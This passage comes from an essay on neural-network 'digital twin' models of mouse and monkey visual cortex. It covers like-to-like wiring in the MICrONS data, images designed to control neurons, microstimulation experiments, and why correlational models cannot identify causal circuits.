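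Next they tried to predict which of 11 types each excitatory neuron belonged to. Anatomists had defined the types by the cells' shapes in the electron microscope images. Across 16,561 neurons, balanced accuracy (the share of each type classified correctly, averaged over the types) was 32 per cent, against 9 per cent for guessing.

The classifier in this second result might have relied on noise in the weights that reflected a neuron's depth, because the cell types sit at different depths in the cortex and calcium imaging gets noisier with depth. Wang and colleagues therefore compared a classifier given only the depth with one given both the depth and the weights. The second fitted the cell types significantly better, with less than one chance in a billion of so large an improvement if the weights added nothing. With so many neurons, however, even a slight improvement can be highly significant.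 The comparison rules out depth as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how far above 9 per cent a classifier using depth alone would have scored.

The weights also seem to reflect properties of the neurons, not just of the recording session. When a neuron was recorded in more than one session, its weights from different sessions were more similar to each other than to the weights of nearby neurons.

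Anatomists identified the cell types, and the borders between areas came from maps of how the cortex responds to bars drifting across a screen. Neither depended on the model, although the borders, like the model's weights, reflect how neurons respond to images. The model put neurons from different sessions on one scale, since every neuron combines the same 512 features. This is useful, and the model predicts facts it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't show what a particular type of cell does in the circuit.

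### Which neurons connect

Neuroscientists already knew that excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, a pattern called like-to-like. Most of the evidence came from small pieces of the primary visual cortex, usually from a single layer. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the MICrONS mouse to ask whether the pattern holds across layers and areas, and at what stage it arises.

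The study started with 148 neurons whose axon reconstructions people had corrected by hand, and 4,811 neurons with known responses that received synapses from them. The corrections covered the whole axon for 84 of the 148 neurons, and only the branches running from the higher areas back to the primary visual cortex for the other 64. Most analyses used the 144 sending neurons and 3,920 receiving neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted well.

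Ding and colleagues measured how similar two neurons are by correlating their responses to the same videos. The living mouse had seen only six short clips often enough to give reliable averages, so they ran the model on 250 new ten-second clips and correlated its responses instead. They tested this method on three other mice, using a long recording of 30 repeated clips as the standard. The model's correlations were closer to the standard than correlations measured directly from six clips.

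Neurons with similar responses could connect more often just because they often lie near each other, and an axon can only form a synapse on a dendrite that it passes. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each sending neuron's partners with two groups of neurons it did not connect to. The first group had dendrites within 5 micrometres of the sending neuron's axon, close enough to have received a synapse. The second group lay in the same region, but their dendrites never came that close.

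The neurons that an axon connected with responded most like the axon's own neuron, those it passed without connecting responded less like it, and those it never approached responded least like it. Axons therefore tend to run near neurons with similar responses, and to connect with the most similar of the neurons they pass. Both effects appeared within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and in the connections in both directions between them.

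Ding and colleagues also measured each pair's opportunity to connect, by adding up the length of dendrite that lay within 5 micrometres of the axon. Within the primary visual cortex, an axon formed on average 1.1 synapses for each millimetre of dendrite it ran beside. The rate rose steadily with how similarly the two neurons responded, whereas it would have stayed about the same if axons had no preference for similar neurons.

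This part of the finding depends very little on the model. The synapse data came from electron microscopy, and Ding and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with correlations measured directly in the mouse. The model mostly made the similarity estimates less noisy, and those estimates predicted connections better than the direct measurements did.

### Features matter, location doesn't

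The model contributed much more to the next result. Two neurons can have similar responses because they respond to the same kind of pattern or because they respond to the same part of the scene, and the correlation between their responses reflects both. The model represents these separately, with 512 weights for what a neuron responds to and a position for where in the scene it responds. Ding and colleagues compared the weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They compared the positions by the angle between them as seen from the mouse's eye.

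| | Do axons run beside more of their dendrite? | Do they form more synapses per millimetre? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with similar features | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons with nearby locations | Yes | No, and slightly fewer within the primary visual cortex |

Location seems to influence where an axon goes, but only features predict which nearby neurons it connects to. Pairs with similar features also had larger synapses and more of them, while pairs with nearby locations did not. Ding and colleagues suggest that the plasticity that strengthens individual synapses between neurons that are active together depends on features and not location.

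Measuring location without the model is possible but difficult. In other mice, the researchers flashed dots on a screen for almost an hour and got usable estimates for only 44 per cent of neurons. For neurons with both estimates, the model's positions agreed well with the measured ones but were shifted towards the centre of the screen. The feature weights have no such direct counterpart in the animal. The model's architecture separates feature from location, and a different architecture might divide a neuron's responses somewhat differently. Ding and colleagues treat the model as a black box and advise caution in interpreting its internal representations.

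Ding and colleagues also tried the traditional measure of similarity, whether two neurons prefer edges at the same angle. In the upper layers of the primary visual cortex, connected neurons did prefer similar angles, as earlier studies had reported, but unconnected neurons that the axon passed were just as similar. The researchers think that neurons in this patch of cortex happen to prefer certain angles. Without the unconnected neurons for comparison, they would have wrongly concluded that neurons there connect selectively to others that prefer similar angles.

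### How large the effects are

The like-to-like effect is widespread but weak. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between how similarly two connected neurons respond and the size of their synapses, which would account for about 0.1 per cent of the variance in size. They give a P value (the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relation) of about 4 × 10⁻²¹, which doesn't fit that correlation. With the 6,608 connected pairs they used, that P value would need a correlation of about 0.12, or 1.3 per cent of the variance. A correlation of 0.032 would have a P value of about 0.009, which is the value they give for the number of synapses. With either correlation, response similarity predicts almost none of the variation in synapse size.

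A weak rule can still matter in a circuit with millions of connections, and incomplete tracing may have made this one look weaker than it is. In the fully corrected axons, a median of 43 per cent of the branch ends were places where the tracers lost the fibre, not counting those at the edge of the block. So some pairs in the comparison groups are probably connected by synapses that the tracing missed, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

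All the wiring data came from one mouse, and the statistical tests treated pairs of neurons as independent samples. The tiny P values therefore show that the pattern is unlikely to be chance within this animal, but they don't measure how much it varies between mice. The earlier studies make it unlikely that like-to-like wiring is peculiar to one mouse, but the contrast between features and location doesn't have the same support.

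### Neurons that share an input

Ding and colleagues also found a pattern involving more than two neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to fine vertical stripes moving left. Its partners could each resemble it in a different way, one preferring vertical stripes, another fine stripes and a third leftward movement, and so have little in common with one another. Or most of them could share the same preference.

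To find out which is closer to the truth, they built a statistical model that predicted the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the pair's similarity alone. They used it to calculate how similar to one another the neurons that receive input from one sender should be. In three of the four kinds of projection, the real neurons were more similar than predicted. The same held with similarities measured directly in the mouse. A sender therefore seems to contact a group of neurons that are similar to one another, and a rule about pairs can't fully describe the wiring.

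Wiring alone can't show whether any of this helps the mouse to see, so Ding and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network of 1,000 units to recognise handwritten digits. Training produced a bias towards connections between similar units, although nothing in the network's design favoured them. The bias was about as weak as the one in the mouse. Units that shared an input also became more alike than the pairwise rule predicted.

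About 10 per cent of the network's connections were both fairly strong and between similar units. When the researchers deleted connections from this set, accuracy fell more than when they deleted the same number of equally strong connections chosen at random. The result held when they changed the size of the network and when they replaced digits with pictures of clothing.

This experiment shows that like-to-like connections can be useful in a network that learns to classify images. It is much weaker evidence about the mouse, which was not trained to recognize digits. The neurons in the wiring study were also all excitatory, while a unit in this kind of network can excite some units and inhibit others.

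### Images designed to excite a neuron

Researchers can also use a model to design experiments on the neurons it was fitted to. In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues used a network trained on a mouse's responses to find the image that should excite a given neuron most. They started with an arbitrary image, calculated how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response, and changed the pixels to raise it. They repeated this many times while limiting the image's contrast. They then showed the finished images to the mouse while recording from the same neurons. Many of the images looked quite unlike the simple striped patches that textbooks associate with the primary visual cortex.

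To find which changes to an image a neuron tolerates, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) made 20 images for each neuron, rather than one best image, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. (This Ding is not the first author of the wiring study, though the teams overlap.) The images had to differ from one another as much as possible, but the model had to predict that each would evoke at least 85 per cent of the response to the best image. The team recorded responses to 5,100 photographs on the first day, trained the networks overnight and tested the new images on the same neurons on the second day.

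Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, below the predicted 85 per cent. As a control, the team changed the best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than any of the varied images were. These control images produced only 55 per cent of the response to the varied ones. The neurons therefore tolerate the specific changes found with the model.

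A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene that affects its response. The varied images revealed that in many neurons this field unexpectedly had two parts. One part needed a particular pattern in a particular place, while the other needed a particular texture but responded to any patch of it.

Ding, Tran and colleagues tested this description by building images from it. Images with one fixed part and one part cut from a texture produced 86 per cent of the response to the varied images, while images that filled the whole receptive field with texture produced 31 per cent. Blanking the fixed part of the best image left 74 per cent of the response, and blanking the other part left 33 per cent.

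A recording that blends two neurons could also appear to have two parts. But electrode recordings showed similar structure, and this structure was no more common in units with signs of contamination. Networks with a different architecture also produced similar images.

The team used the model to form the hypothesis and then tested it in mice. The neurons responded to the images, and that result holds even if the network computes its predictions in a completely different way from the cortex. For most of these tests, the team chose neurons that the model predicted would tolerate a lot of variation, but a further check on neurons chosen at random from those the model predicted well gave the same result.

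There is less evidence for the proposed purpose of the two parts. Ding, Tran and colleagues suggest that these neurons help to detect the edges of objects, where a fine texture often meets a coarser one. They gave the model a large set of images made by filling the outlines of birds, and the backgrounds around them, with stripes. The model predicted that 99.1 per cent of neurons would respond most to an image that contained a boundary between fine and coarse texture, but the team did not show these images to the mice.

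### A hierarchy among neighbours

The same study also used the MICrONS mouse to test Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that neurons which tolerate shifts in an image do so by combining inputs from neurons which don't. If so, neurons should tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them input.

Researchers could not show the MICrONS mouse new images because it was dead. Ding, Tran and colleagues instead used its digital twin to predict responses to photographs, trained another network on those predictions, and used that network to design a varied set of images for each neuron. They measured a neuron's tolerance by how much its images differed. On their scale, a simulated neuron that responds to only one pattern scores 0, and one that responds to the pattern at any phase scores 1. In three living mice, tolerance estimated this way correlated at 0.46 with estimates from a network trained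 directly on the mice's responses to photographs. The method therefore works, but its estimate for any one neuron is rough.

Only 19 sending neurons and 570 receiving neurons met the criteria. Connected partners had more similar best images than near misses did, but similarity was low in both groups (0.06 and 0.03, where 1 means identical). Tolerance rose from sender to receiver by an average of 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in near misses, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Senders with low tolerance also formed more synapses per millimetre of dendrite they passed.

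The two findings that Ding, Tran and colleagues cite in favour of a hierarchy may be nearly the same finding. The receiving neurons were no more tolerant, on average, than the near misses, so the larger rise in tolerance in connected pairs must come mainly from the senders. Less tolerant neurons make more connections and therefore count more in the average. This is compatible with Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, but it doesn't show that a neuron becomes tolerant by combining its inputs. With only 19 senders from one mouse, the evidence is also weak.

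### Digital twins outside the mouse cortex

In *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, Qiu, Schmors and colleagues (2026) built a digital twin of the signals that travel from the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps a mouse flee predators and catch prey. They imaged the endings of nerve fibres from the retina in three mice and trained the model on responses to natural films. They then checked its predicted responses to flickering screens and moving bars against recordings.

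A classifier predicted how deep in the colliculus a fibre ended from its 64 readout weights, with a balanced accuracy of 58 per cent, where chance was 20 per cent. It predicted a fibre's response type with 73 per cent accuracy, where chance was 5 per cent. Depth is anatomical, but Qiu and colleagues had defined the response types by grouping the fibres' responses to flicker and moving bars. The second figure is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the classifier was using one description of the responses to predict another.

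Qiu and colleagues also showed the model an object approaching on a collision course. For a few response types, the predicted activity peaked at a fixed delay after the object reached a certain apparent size, between about 10 and 15 degrees across. Such fibres could signal an imminent collision to the mouse, but this is a hypothesis that they haven't yet tested in an animal.

Researchers have also used the method in macaque monkeys, in a visual area called V4 whose neurons prefer curves, textures and other complex shapes. They designed images for individual neurons and showed them to one monkey later the same day. These images excited the neurons more than the best natural images the model could find. Neurons along the same electrode also tended to have similar preferred images, which suggests that V4 may group similar neurons in columns. The electrodes gave only rough locations for the neurons,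 so this is still not anatomical evidence.

### A mechanism, or a constraint on one?

The wiring rule is the most important of these results for understanding how the cortex works, because it concerns real synapses and rules out one model of how they are arranged. If excitatory axons in this cortex connected to whatever they happened to pass, features would predict synapses no better than proximity does. Ding and colleagues found that features predict them better.

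However, a rule about which neurons connect doesn't establish what the connections do. Like-to-like excitation could amplify a faint stimulus, fill in a missing part of a picture or keep activity going after the picture disappears. Which of these happens would depend partly on the strength of inhibition, and the calcium imaging didn't record inhibitory neurons.

It also isn't clear what causes what. Neurons might connect because they respond alike, or they might respond alike partly because one excites the other. A third neuron that drives both could make their responses similar and, by making them active together, strengthen the synapse between them. Electron microscopy shows one brain at one moment, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

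In Craver's terms, the rule describes part of how a mechanism is organised, but not what its parts do. It is a useful constraint because it is specific. In any proposed mechanism for this piece of cortex, similar features must raise the chance of a synapse and nearby locations must not.

We need experiments that change the circuit to turn the constraint into a mechanism. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes an experiment that comes close to doing this. The researchers found neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex that respond to illusory contours, which are edges an animal perceives where the picture contains none. When they activated these neurons with light while the mouse saw nothing, the surrounding population produced the activity pattern that represents the contour. Activating neurons that respond to the real segments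 of the picture did not have this effect in that area.

One would expect this result if neurons with similar preferences excite one another. But it can't show that like-to-like connections were responsible, because the researchers chose the neurons by their responses, without a map of their synapses. A direct test would remove synapses between similar neurons and spare equally strong ones between dissimilar neurons, as Ding and colleagues did in their artificial network.

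## Interventions as a test of brain models

Removing chosen synapses from a living cortex is very hard, but researchers can make simpler changes, such as altering one feature of an image or passing current through one electrode. Predicting the result of such a change is a harder test of a model than predicting responses to natural films. Features in a natural film often occur together, so a model can predict well by relying on anything that usually accompanies the real cause. Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed separates the cause from what usually accompanies it.

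### Outlines and fur

Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes a second for each unit of rounded outline in an image and ignores fur. In the photographs used for training and testing, every rounded outline belongs to a furry animal, and the two features always have the same strength. Model A predicts the neuron's firing rate by multiplying the strength of the outline by 10, and model B does so by multiplying the strength of the fur by 10.

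| Image | Outline | Fur | Neuron | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph of a distant cat | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Photograph of a nearby cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Drawing of a smooth disc | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both models perfectly predict the neuron's responses to the photographs, and a million more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Any model whose two weights add up to 10 would do equally well, including one that multiplies the outline by 13 and the fur by −3. The disc distinguishes all of these models at once. The neuron responds to it with 10 spikes a second, while model B predicts none and the third model predicts 13.

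The disc is a new kind of input, so it belongs to the second of the five tests. The same logic applies to the fourth test, where the experimenter changes the circuit itself.

### Eleven firing rates

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to design images that drove neurons in area V4 of macaques beyond the activity levels that natural images produced. Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues at Harvard University have since compared models by how well they can control neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) describes their main result. Leading AI models seemed to predict monkeys' visual neurons equally well, but they differed when the researchers used each one to design images that should set a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far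 outside its natural range.

Brain models needed a harder test. Hundreds of them score within 0.1 of each other when researchers correlate their predictions with activity in high-level visual cortex, according to Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard object-recognition network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm makes small changes to each picture to cause a mistake, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway.

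On the first day, the team recorded from face-selective patches of the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, in a macaque looking at photographs. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of internal features to the responses to 800 photographs, separately for each of two networks. On other photographs, the two networks predicted the responses of many sites with nearly identical accuracy.

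The team then chose ten photographs as starting points. For each one, they adjusted the pixels much as Walker and colleagues had for mice, and made 11 versions that should suppress the neurons, leave them as they were or excite them by graded amounts. The monkey saw these images the next day. Averaged over five sites in each of two monkeys, firing followed the intended levels with these correlations:

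| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Second monkey | 0.31 | 0.71 |

In the first monkey, the intended level therefore accounts for about 73 per cent of the variance in firing with one network and 22 per cent with the other. The gap is large, and it appeared in both animals. These figures show that the adversarially trained network can be used to raise and lower a neuron's firing in the intended order, but not that it can be used to set a chosen rate, because a correlation ignores errors of scale.

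Images made with the adversarially trained network emphasised the contours of faces, while those made with the ordinary network relied more on local texture such as hair and fur. This difference may explain what went wrong.

That study covered only ten sites and two networks. Binxu Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, described a larger comparison, with recordings from areas V3 and V4 as well as IT in five macaques, and models based on ten networks. All the networks except AlexNet, a design from 2012, were similarly accurate on held-out photographs, but the images designed with them differed a great deal. Those from the adversarially trained versions of ResNet and the vision transformer, a different type of network, consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Because two quite different architectures benefited, the training method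 seems to matter more here than the architecture.

### Why a good predictor can fail at control

Binxu Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace the problem to how regression assigns weights. Take a neuron whose response depends on two features:

predicted response = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Here *x*₁ is a coarse feature, such as a contour, and *x*₂ is a fine one, such as the grain of a texture. In natural photographs, the coarse feature typically varies by 1 unit and the fine one by only 0.02, independently of each other. Suppose the real neuron has weights of 1 and 0, but the regression gives 1 and 5.

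The second weight is badly wrong, but the error hardly affects predictions for photographs because the weight multiplies a feature that varies little. The model's predictions still correlate at 0.995 with the neuron's true response.

To design an image that excites the neuron, the algorithm finds the change that raises the predicted response fastest. This change is proportional to the weights, with five parts fine feature to one part coarse. A change of length 1 raises the fine feature by 0.98 and the coarse one by 0.20. The model predicts that the response will rise by 5.1, but the real neuron's response rises by 0.20, about 4 per cent as much. The fine feature has moved 49 times as far as it typically varies, so the image is unlike any photograph the model was fitted to.

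The same arithmetic explains why, in the Harvard experiments, some models that couldn't drive neurons with their own images could still predict which images from other models would work. If a better model's image raises only the coarse feature, by 1 unit, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 1, because its error involves a feature that this image doesn't change.

Regression tends to make this sort of mistake because the data barely constrain the weight on a feature that barely varies. In ordinary regression, the second weight would be 50 times as uncertain as the first. Ridge regression, which the Harvard team used, penalises large weights, which should reduce the error but may not eliminate it. Binxu Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large tables of noisy numbers, to predict which weights are most prone to error, given the number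 of images, the number of features and the noise in the neuron's responses.

This linear account leaves out the network that turns pixels into features. Prince and colleagues fitted both versions of ResNet-50 to the same neurons, so the difference in control must come largely from the networks themselves. The Harvard team's interpretation is that adversarial training may produce features closer to those the neurons use. It may also make a network less sensitive to fine detail, so that a wrong weight has less effect when an algorithm changes the pixels. The two explanations overlap, and the correlations alone don't distinguish them.

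Researchers could test this by allowing only changes that keep an image looking natural, which Binxu Wang and colleagues recommend for better control. If the ordinary network then did as well as the adversarially trained one, its errors would come mostly from changes that make images look unnatural. But this restriction can also hide a model's mistakes. Prince and colleagues let the model alone determine the changes, without an image generator to keep the results realistic, because a generator adds its own biases.

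How much a failure of control matters depends on what the model is used to claim. A model that fails only on strange textures may still predict responses to ordinary scenes well, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a neuron responds to fur.

### Images that make models disagree

To choose between two models, a researcher can search for images on which their predictions differ most. In the example of outlines and fur, the search would find the smooth disc. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte named such images "controversial stimuli" in 2020.

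In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte explains the method with handwritten digits. People and the models both read clear digits almost perfectly, so these digits can't show which model resembles people. The researchers instead make an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see.

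In the 2020 study, people judged hundreds of these images. Networks that had learned the typical appearance of each digit predicted people's judgements better than networks that had learned only to assign labels, but none of the candidates fully accounted for the judgements. A controversial image can show which of two models is closer to the truth, even if both are still far from it.

The Harvard team applied the method to neurons in monkeys. Binxu Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reported that a neuron's firing fell when the monkeys saw images that should excite it according to the ordinary network but suppress it according to the adversarially trained one. Firing rose when the predictions were reversed. The two networks seem to share the features that predict responses to photographs. The features found only in the ordinary network look more like the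 fur in the example, which merely accompanies the real cause.

This result is in one way stronger than the difference in control scores. The control test used images generated separately from each network, so the two networks were tested on different images. With controversial images, both models predicted the neuron's response to the same picture, and the actual response could match only one of the predictions.

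### What carries over to models trained on recordings

These networks learned their features from images, and the researchers used brain data only to fit the final weights. The mouse model of Wang, Fahey and colleagues learned its features from neural responses, so the Harvard findings may not apply to it.

The argument about weights does apply to the mouse model, because researchers also fit a weighted sum for each of its neurons, sometimes to only 16 minutes of natural video. If a feature in the shared core varies little in those films, its weight will be poorly determined. Pooling recordings from other mice improves the core, but it can't show how this neuron responds to that feature. Accuracy on natural films is therefore weak evidence that the mouse model could be used to set a neuron's activity to 11 levels.

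The ranking of the networks doesn't transfer to networks trained on neural recordings. Adversarial training may help networks trained on photographs because they can learn textures that monkey neurons ignore, but a network trained on those neurons may already ignore them too. There is some reason for optimism, since Ding, Tran and colleagues used networks trained on mouse recordings to design images that excited the neurons nearly as strongly as predicted. However, they aimed for responses near the top of the range. It would be harder to produce a whole series of chosen response levels and to compare the results with those of rival models.

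A fair comparison would test the mouse model and an adversarially trained image network at the same 11 levels on the same mouse neurons. If the regression theory is right, control in this experiment should improve with more recording time per neuron even after accuracy on natural films has levelled off, because the extra data would keep refining weights that hardly affect the accuracy score.

The other family of models forecasts neural activity from earlier or neighbouring activity, and the obvious way to test these models is to change that activity. Image control can't test them because they often receive no image.

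### Electrical stimulation in monkeys

Even perfect control of a neuron through images would not show what the neuron does for the animal. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish information that a system merely encodes from representation in a stronger sense, and propose using causal perturbation to measure the stronger kind. For example, a neuron might fire reliably for faces without any other part of the brain using its signal to recognise them. Stimulating the neuron and watching the animal's choices gives direct evidence about whether the signal is used.

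Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used a model to plan such an experiment in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*. They trained a network on images with an added constraint that nearby units should respond alike, so its sheet of units developed patches for faces and other categories, somewhat like the cortex. They then placed a simulated grid of 64 electrodes on the sheet where its responses best matched those of the real electrodes in a monkey's IT cortex, giving each real electrode one counterpart in the model.

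To simulate a pulse of current, they raised the activity of units near the chosen electrode:

added activity = *F* × exp(−*d*/λ)

*F* is the activity at the electrode, which the researchers capped at 200 spikes a second, *d* is the distance from the electrode, and λ is a length that grows with the current. The effect falls to 37 per cent at a distance of λ and to 14 per cent at twice that distance. The researchers took this rule from earlier measurements of how current spreads, so the network didn't learn it.

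The monkey looked at a picture and chose which of two alternatives it resembled. The alternatives were the first and last in a series of seven computer-generated images that gradually raised the response at one electrode. The model predicted how far stimulation at that electrode would shift the monkey's choices, and the team tested the combinations of electrode and images with the largest predicted shifts.

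| | Does the size of the predicted shift correlate with the real one? | Did stimulation shift choices overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, two monkeys | Yes (0.58 and 0.53) | No significant shift |
| Experiment 2, one monkey | No (0.09) | Yes (*P* = 0.043) |

Neither experiment gave both of the results needed for a convincing success. The lack of correlation in the second may mean little, because its reported *P* value of 0.8 implies only about ten combinations, too few to rule out a correlation as strong as the first experiment's. The team couldn't repeat the second experiment in the other monkey because the signal from its electrodes had deteriorated.

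A bigger concern is that Mehrer and colleagues, as they acknowledge, have not yet run controls with randomly chosen stimulation sites and images. A simple rule that needs no network might also predict the direction of the shift in the second experiment. Under this rule, stimulating an electrode makes the monkey lean towards the picture that evokes the stronger response at that electrode. The rule might work because the team built the image series from the electrodes' recorded responses. The network would improve on it by predicting which sites produce large shifts, but only the first experiment supports that.

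Still, this is a real intervention on a circuit, and the model made its predictions beforehand. The experiment tests how a local change affects a choice. The network makes that choice by comparing patterns of activity in its deepest layer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can predict how activity spreads through synapses to other neurons.

### Perturbing neurons that a model learned from recordings

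Work in mice shows that a model could go badly wrong by treating correlation as influence. In 2019, Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey made single excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex fire using optogenetics, a technique that genetically modifies neurons so that light can activate them. On average, nearby neurons fired less, and those with preferences similar to the activated neuron's were suppressed more than those with different preferences.

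This is surprising because Ding, Fahey and colleagues found that similar excitatory neurons are more likely to connect. The likely explanation is that an excitatory neuron also excites inhibitory ones, which then reduce the activity of its neighbours. A model trained on recordings would learn that neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together. If its users then raised the activity of one neuron in the model, it could well predict increased activity in other neurons whose activity falls in the real cortex.

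Christos Sourmpis, Guillaume Bellec and colleagues tested this more directly. They fitted recurrent networks to electrical recordings from simulations and mice, then tested how well the networks predicted activity during optogenetic interventions that weren't in the training data. Generic networks of the kind most researchers use predicted it poorly. Some biological constraints, such as structured connections between separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions, which supports Xiao-Jing Wang's case for building known anatomy into models. The result suggests that models fitted to recordings may still predict interventions poorly. However, the networks were much smaller than foundation models and weren't pretrained on other animals, so the study doesn't show whether scale would help.

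The evidence is more encouraging at the level of whole regions. Researchers trained a network to forecast people's resting fMRI activity, perturbed one region at a time in the network, and compared the simulated spread with the responses that doctors record when they electrically stimulate the human cortex. The two patterns were strongly similar. Much of that similarity could come from the distance between regions, because nearby regions tend to have correlated activity and to respond to each other's stimulation. The network would have to predict the recorded responses better than distance and ordinary correlation do before we could conclude that it had learned how regions influence each other.

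The equivalent experiment is feasible for the large pretrained models of single neurons. Researchers could film a few thousand neurons in a mouse, adapt a model such as OmniMouse to them, activate individual neurons with light, and compare how the other neurons respond with the model's predictions. Before activating any neurons, they would have to publish those predictions and the rule for translating a flash of light into a change in the model's input. A rule chosen afterwards could make almost any model appear to fit the results.

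### Noema's simulated perturbations

In *Noema*, Adeli (2026) presents a single model that can predict fMRI responses to an image, decode what a person saw, or fill in the activity of some brain regions from others. Adeli trained it separately on two sets of 7-tesla fMRI scans. It scored higher than the models it was compared with at predicting responses and, when also given the image, at filling in missing activity.

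The trained model can also simulate an experiment. It predicts activity throughout the visual areas from an image. A user then changes the predicted activity of one region, and the model predicts how the others would respond. Adeli checked these simulations against measured correlations between regions when a person sees the same image several times. The simulated responses matched those correlations more closely than responses from a ridge regression did when it was perturbed in the same way.

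Using repeated viewings of one image is sensible because it removes the most obvious reason for activity in two regions to rise together, that both respond to what is on the screen. But other shared causes remain, such as changes in alertness or a signal from a third region.

Suppose regions P and Q both receive a signal from region R and have no connection with each other. Across repeated viewings, the signal from R has a variance of 1, and P and Q each add independent variation, also with a variance of 1. The activity of P and Q then has a correlation of 0.5. If P is 1 unit above its average, the best guess is that Q is half a unit above its own.

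A model that had learned this relation would match the measured correlation perfectly. If a user raised P by 1 unit in the model, Q would rise by 0.5. In the real brain, raising P by 1 unit with an electrode would leave Q unchanged, because no signal travels from P to Q. A high P is normally evidence that R is high, but not when the electrode has forced P up.

*Noema* compares a simulated intervention with data in which nobody intervened, so the comparison doesn't test causal claims. A model can do well on it even if it represents input shared by two regions as influence of one on the other. Beating ridge regression doesn't change this, since the regression was fitted to the same kind of recordings. The result does show that Noema captures how regions vary together better than a simple linear method, which is useful for filling in missing data.

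Adeli suggests using Noema to screen hypotheses about how regions interact, which is reasonable if experiments follow. Researchers could test the model by sending brief pulses through the electrodes that surgeons implant in some people with epilepsy. Noema would have to predict which other regions respond, how strongly and in which direction, and do so better than a table of correlations between regions, which can be computed without a model.

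## Why different mechanisms can fit the same recordings

Several circuits may produce the same recordings, so we can't always determine which neuron or region drives which by building a better model of those recordings. A mechanism is identifiable when it is the only one compatible with the available data. If two mechanisms are compatible, a model can fit the data perfectly and still have learned the wrong one.

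### Three circuits and one correlation

Suppose that the activity of neurons A and B has a correlation of 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure each neuron's activity from its average, in units that give it a variance of 1. At least three circuits could be responsible:

- A drives B. B's activity is 0.6 times A's, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.64.
- B drives A. A's activity is 0.6 times B's, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.64.
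- A hidden neuron, H, drives both. The activity of each is 0.775 times H's, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.40.

All three circuits give A and B a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If the noise follows a normal distribution, those numbers fix the probability of every possible recording of the pair. The three circuits therefore fit equally well, whether the recording lasts a minute or a century. They differ only when someone interferes:

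| Circuit | Best guess for B when A happens to be 1 | Change in B when an experimenter raises A by 1 | Change in A when an experimenter raises B by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B drives A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| H drives both | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Raising A shows whether A drives B. If it doesn't, the experimenter still has to raise B to find out whether B drives A.

Real circuits can also combine these causes, so a model that fits perfectly can still get the sign of an influence wrong. Suppose the shared input from H contributes 0.8 to the correlation and A's weak inhibition of B contributes −0.2. The correlation is still 0.6, but raising A by 1 would now lower B by 0.2.

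Timing sometimes helps, since causes come before effects. But calcium imaging is too slow to show which of two connected neurons fired first. Electrodes are fast enough, but H's signal might reach A slightly before it reaches B, which would make it look as though A drives B.

### When most of the circuit is missing

Recordings in mammals miss most of the circuit, so there are many candidates for H. Unrecorded neurons also cause a problem for models of dynamics, the rules by which activity at one moment leads to activity at the next. These models have to separate the activity a circuit generates itself from the activity caused by input from other regions.

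Suppose a recorded region has activity of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 at four successive moments. The region might have a fading memory, keeping 90 per cent of its activity from each moment to the next and receiving no input. Or it might have no memory and receive successive inputs of 9, 8.1 and 7.29 from an unrecorded region. Both mechanisms produce the same recordings. An experimenter could distinguish them by silencing the recorded region at the third moment. Its activity at the fourth moment would then be 0 under the first mechanism and 7.29 under the second.

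*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake dynamical misattribution. It can occur in any model that has to infer both its inputs and the circuit's own rules. Such a model can reproduce every neuron's activity from an invented input, without learning any of the rules.

### Good predictors with invented features

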